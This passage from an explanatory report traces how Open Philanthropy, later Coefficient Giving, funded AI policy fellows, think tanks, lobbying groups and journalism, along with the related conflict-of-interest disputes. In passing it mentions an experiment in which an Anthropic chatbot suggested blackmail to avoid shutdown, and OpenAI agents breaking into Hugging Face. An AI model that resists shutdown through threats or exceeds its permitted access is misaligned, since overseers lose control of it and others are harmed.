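Offices accept these fellows because they cannot afford enough experts of their own. Moore said that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships, and Zwetsloot had said in October that he hoped they would one day be "no longer necessary". The sums are also small compared with ordinary lobbying. According to Lazzaro, five of the largest technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

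### Grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks than it had to the first fellows. The two largest recipients named in the October article were Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation, an old and influential research institute that does much of its work for the government.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
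| CSET | 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the center |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Continued operation and expansion |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million (Politico) or $14 million (Open Philanthropy) | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China center |

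Bordelon was right that CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. After the 2021 grant, CSET put its total funding at over $100 million, of which $97 million came from Open Philanthropy's two grants. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page lists $2 million for the center's program on AI and cybersecurity in 2019, and the foundation gave another $3 million in 2022.

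Bordelon's figure of more than $15 million for RAND in 2023 is, if anything, too low. Open Philanthropy now lists the biosecurity gift at $14 million, without explaining the difference, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the October gift, which he did not include. The total for the year was therefore at least $26 million. He also described the April gift too narrowly, as money to research existential AI risk. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion, and he put it into policy training and a fund for research on technology and security.

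Matheny links many of these grants. He was CSET's founding director, then held technology posts in the Biden White House, and moved to RAND in 2022. Explaining its first grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy praised him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. It funded CSET again after he left, and later funded him at RAND too.

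In explaining its grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy listed the risk that the center might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. This makes it harder to argue that the foundation set out to buy regulation. Karnofsky had held a similar view in 2016. By 2023, several people at institutions the foundation funded were recommending licensing, including Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work it had funded in 2020. CSET and RAND both told Bordelon that funders had no say over their conclusions.

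### OpenAI, Anthropic and the case against licensing

The charge that Open Philanthropy's grants served AI companies is based on its ties to two of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo also sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company in September 2023. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, had once been Karnofsky's roommate.

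Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. These answers address personal profit, except for whatever stake Karnofsky's household had through his wife. They don't address a subtler conflict of interest. Moskovitz told Politico that he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety of transformative AI. A funder who believes that a company makes AI safer has a reason to want it to succeed, even if he gives away all his returns.

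Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would turn these ties into a commercial advantage. Few companies could meet the requirements, she said, so the rule "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected any limit on who may work on "risky" AI to favor today's leading companies. Both thought the focus on catastrophe crowded out attention to present-day harms, and Gebru had made the same complaint to The Washington Post.

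Levine thought that the costs would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that start-ups and independent researchers "need not be subject to such requirements" because they build less dangerous systems. Whether he is right depends on where the law sets the threshold and which competitors are considered. Small companies below the threshold would avoid the cost and gain a slight advantage over the largest companies, but one that wanted to build a frontier model would first need a license from a regulator that the established companies already know how to deal with. Licensing could therefore help most start-ups and still protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the few that might become direct rivals.

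The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners." Not all large developers have welcomed government control since then. According to the advocacy group Encode, reporters learned in 2026 that the White House was considering an order requiring government approval before companies released AI models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had helped persuade the president not to sign an AI order. However, Meta had promoted open-source AI since at least 2023, and approval rules could be especially hard on models that anyone can download.

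### RAND and Biden's executive order

The best evidence that people at an Open Philanthropy grantee affected policy is about RAND. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another billionaire's group of policy organizations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet." RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

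President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and on December 15 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write it. Senate Commerce Committee (2024), a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, repeats the main findings. Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which required companies to report to the government on how they trained their most powerful models and how those models did in safety tests. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September. Cruz wanted to discredit the order, but anyone can check his claim about the recommendations by comparing their published text with the order's.

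Politico also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees objected to its work on AI. Schreckinger (2023), summarizing Bordelon's reporting in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, wrote that some feared RAND, after taking Open Philanthropy's money, had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. RAND played down its part in the executive order. Its spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday, who described sharing research and expertise with policymakers as RAND's normal business.

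These reports give good evidence that RAND staff shaped the order's text, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy did. None indicates that the foundation asked for a provision or saw a draft. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House and would have had contacts there without any grant. Alstott was already circulating his licensing proposal in the month of the foundation's first 2023 gift to RAND, so that gift probably did not pay for it. And the order required companies to file reports, not to get the licenses that he and Matheny wanted.

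The money could still have mattered in other ways, for example by letting RAND hire more people to work on AI. Bordelon told Schreckinger that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its grants beyond naming a focus area. He thought this was enough to create an echo chamber, because think tanks moved toward the subject and critics became reluctant to speak on the record about a possible funder.

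### A complaint from Johns Hopkins

One researcher, the Rutgers University biosecurity specialist Nancy Connell, did speak on the record, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from the end of 2023 on effective altruists in Washington. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She claimed that her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if they had to ignore other topics, and said this was explicitly to win more grants from the foundation.

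The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. It also said that its work was not directed toward existential threats and that the foundation had not funded it to study them. The second point does not fully address Connell's claim, which was about catastrophic risks, because a pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival. The first point is stronger, since the center's existing work may have attracted the grants, but it does not rule out later pressure to do more of that work.

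Politico cited no internal document or second witness from the center to support Connell's claims. Connell also called effective altruism a "cult". Several other researchers made related complaints about Washington as a whole, some anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement. Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that its focus on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research."

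The feature also contains evidence that the network's influence had limits. At a screening on Capitol Hill in November, a director at the Future of Life Institute pressed Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI. Lieu would not commit, and afterward wondered aloud why so few people came to him about bias in facial recognition.

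## Lobbying, Senate inquiries and later reporting, 2024 to 2026

Politico's 2023 articles were mostly about indirect influence, through fellows' salaries and grants to think tanks. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, published on February 23, 2024, Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits worried about extinction from AI, had begun to lobby Washington directly. Both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Bordelon wrote that they drew money from "organizations with close ties to the AI industry", and named Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Lightspeed Grants.

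The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics repeated the objections they had made to licensing a few months earlier.

The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* complained that Bordelon had left out what industry spent on lobbying. The magazine cited a CNBC tally, based on data from the nonprofit OpenSecrets, of $957 million in lobbying in 2023 by companies with an interest in AI. That sum covers the companies' lobbying on every subject, and the companies included Spotify and Tesla. The magazine guessed that a fifth of it concerned AI, which would mean that industry outspent the safety groups by about 200 to one. It gave no evidence for that share, but the safety groups spent just under $1 million a year on lobbying, so the companies would have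 matched them by spending a tenth of one percent of their lobbying money on AI. The comparison omits fellowships and think-tank grants, on which Open Philanthropy spent far more than these groups spent on lobbyists.

Bordelon turned to the industry's lobbying in May 2024, describing a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta and supported by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They seemed to be winning. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI Task Force and had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called federal licensing "the wrong path". His co-chair, Ted Lieu, had once said advanced AI "freaked" him out, but now wanted to know the specific threat before legislating.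 Lieu had been noncommittal in November 2023, so the campaign may have strengthened doubts he already had.

### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* presented the letters as an inquiry into technology companies that paid officials' salaries. Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House said in April that they had met every deadline so far after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that people on IPA assignments had done the rest of the work. He asked the agencies to list them, describe their work and provide their written agreements by July 15.

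In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited Bordelon's October 2023 article for critics' "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their funders. He relied on a New York Post article for the stronger claim that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. He then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside to limit competition. That does not follow from grants by Moskovitz's foundation. Meta, which Moskovitz had co-founded as Facebook, was helping to lead the campaign against strict rules.

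Cruz also accepted only half of the argument made by the critics quoted in Politico. They had complained that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms such as biased algorithms, but Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" in his letter.

He had better evidence that nobody was tracking the assignments. Agencies do not have to report them to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the program.

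On September 13, Cruz sent Matheny his letter about RAND and the executive order. He asked for an account of RAND's role and the names of staff who had worked on the order or had taken pay from another organization since January 2021. In much of the letter, Cruz accuses RAND of helping the administration to censor social media. In the copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he also describes Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, and cites Bordelon's February article in a footnote.

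Bordelon had written only that Open Philanthropy had close ties to the industry and that Moskovitz financed it. A company's charitable arm spends the company's money or answers to its managers, and Bordelon did not report that Open Philanthropy did either. Reporters had instead traced money going to AI companies, through the foundation's grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Cruz was more careful with the size of the AI grants to RAND, and his figure of $16 million matches the foundation's own records.

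Axios wrote that the July letters could lead to a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, covered the letters in April 2026. Its article mentions no reply from the agencies, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

### The Washington Examiner on Horizon and the White House

In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), the Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times as much as Horizon's first grant. This helped fill a gap in Bordelon's account about the funding that followed that grant.

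The Examiner also counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It focused more on what the fellows worked on. Many effective altruists want to limit exports of advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's profiles of its fellows mention the subject. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them.

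Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The profiles give stronger evidence than Bordelon had in 2023 that fellows worked on policies many in the movement favored. They do not show that the fellows changed anyone's position, because national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons.

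Horizon replied that it did "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decided what fellows worked on. A person close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of export controls or of effective altruism, and some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments. The article also repeated the doubtful claim that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress.

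In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on Ben Buchanan's White House job, using records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that Matheny, who worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used the IPA to bring Buchanan in from CSET. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the arrangement was not the kind of private subsidy that Cruz had described.

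The article's case rests on overlapping interests. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration, in a 2025 letter, to keep export controls. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. The letter is evidence that Anthropic liked the policy, but not that Anthropic or its investor had asked for it. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the outlet that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

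### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader accusation in a post on X in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

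Open Philanthropy answered that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about.

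Later research by the Seismic Foundation supports Adelstein, finding that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. If the donors' campaigns had caused the distrust, one would expect existential risk, their main subject, to rank higher. Seismic wants people to worry more about AI safety, so it had no obvious reason to understate their concern. The comparison with China is also weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each.

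Sacks took his account of the money from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organizations concerned with AI catastrophe. *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year's AI news, gave her total as half a billion dollars since 2014, close to the sum that the foundation had confirmed to readers of The Washington Post's article. By November 2025 her total was over $1 billion, and in October 2026 she put it at $2.879 billion.

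The last figure includes projected grants as well as grants already made, so it does not measure what donors had spent. If it did, the increase would mean they had given up to $1.9 billion in about eleven months. Weiss-Blatt considers Moskovitz's foundation by far the largest of these donors. It expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), and roughly half of that was for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other $1 billion also had to cover farm animal welfare and the foundation's other causes. So close to half of the increase, and probably much more, must have come from other donors or from money that nobody had yet spent. Because the total includes forecasts, it also cannot be accurate to the nearest million.

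The total also covers more than "propaganda". Roytburg writes that Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of entities, from university labs to blogs. One large recipient in the field is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. It received a grant of about $36.6 million from the foundation in November 2025 for technical research.

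### The foundation's stake in Anthropic

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving the same month as Sacks's post. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, later told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and that the foundation still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure.

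Earlier in 2025, Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic shares to his charity, which affected the conflict-of-interest charge more. The Washington Examiner put the stake at roughly $500 million and wrote that he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That day The New York Times, in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reported that Moskovitz's early investment was likely to be worth "billions". In September, Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, had put it at more than $7.7 billion without giving a source.

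The transfer answers the charge that Moskovitz stood to get richer, but it also gives a financial interest to the foundation that funds the AI policy work, because that foundation now holds the shares. In 2023, critics who invoked the Senate's ethics rule on fellows had to argue that a funder's policy aims counted as an "interest". They no longer need that argument for a fellow who works on AI law and is paid with Good Ventures' money, because Good Ventures will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

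Bass goes much further, arguing that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders depend on Anthropic's shares. He cites no METR finding that he thinks the money changed. He also says, again without a source, that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014 came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, so its grantees did not depend on Anthropic's success in those years.

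They may come to depend on it more. TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink too. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to such a fall.

The shares also complicate grantees' work on other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in staff from Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's main funder was a foundation with a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

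In October 2026 Coefficient Giving promised to give any shares it gets from future investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the purpose is to keep the funder's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies they fund.

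This pledge is a stronger safeguard than a promise to spend the profits well, because the foundation gives up the shares before it can gain from them. But it covers future equity, so it apparently excludes the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz had already transferred. It also makes those shares harder to defend, because if the foundation needs to give away equity for its policy work to be credible, the same should apply to a stake worth billions.

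Some of the growing fortune will go to health in any case. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on November 30 that the foundation and Good Ventures would raise their support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $4.5 billion over three years. He said they expected much more money for such programs in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors.

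Anthropic's founders may be among the other donors. All seven have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come. If a large share of the founders' money does pass through the foundation, Cruz's phrase about a charitable arm will be more accurate than when he wrote it.

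### Paid creators and grants for journalism

Nitasha Tiku had earlier reported on campus recruitment. Her April 2026 Washington Post article, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, covered safety groups that pay social media creators to reach the general public. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their content in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

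The groups pay YouTubers because it gets them a much larger audience. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Seeking attention can make videos less accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video failed until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Sponsored creators don't always agree with the groups. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told Tiku he leaned toward thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

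Tiku names no Coefficient Giving grant behind these campaigns, and the foundation declined to comment. Its connection to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is much clearer. On October 4, 2026, Semafor's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that the center would give $10 million to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's public grants database, shows that Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million of the $26.0 million the center had received, or 89 percent.

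*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR was to receive another $250,000 separately. Bass accuses the Tarbell Center of placing "AI Doom" articles in major publications, but showing that the grants changed the coverage would require comparing funded reporters' work with that of their colleagues, which he does not do.

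AI companies fund journalism programs too. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that in September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to an AI fellowship program at the Lenfest Institute. OpenAI was the only funder of that round.
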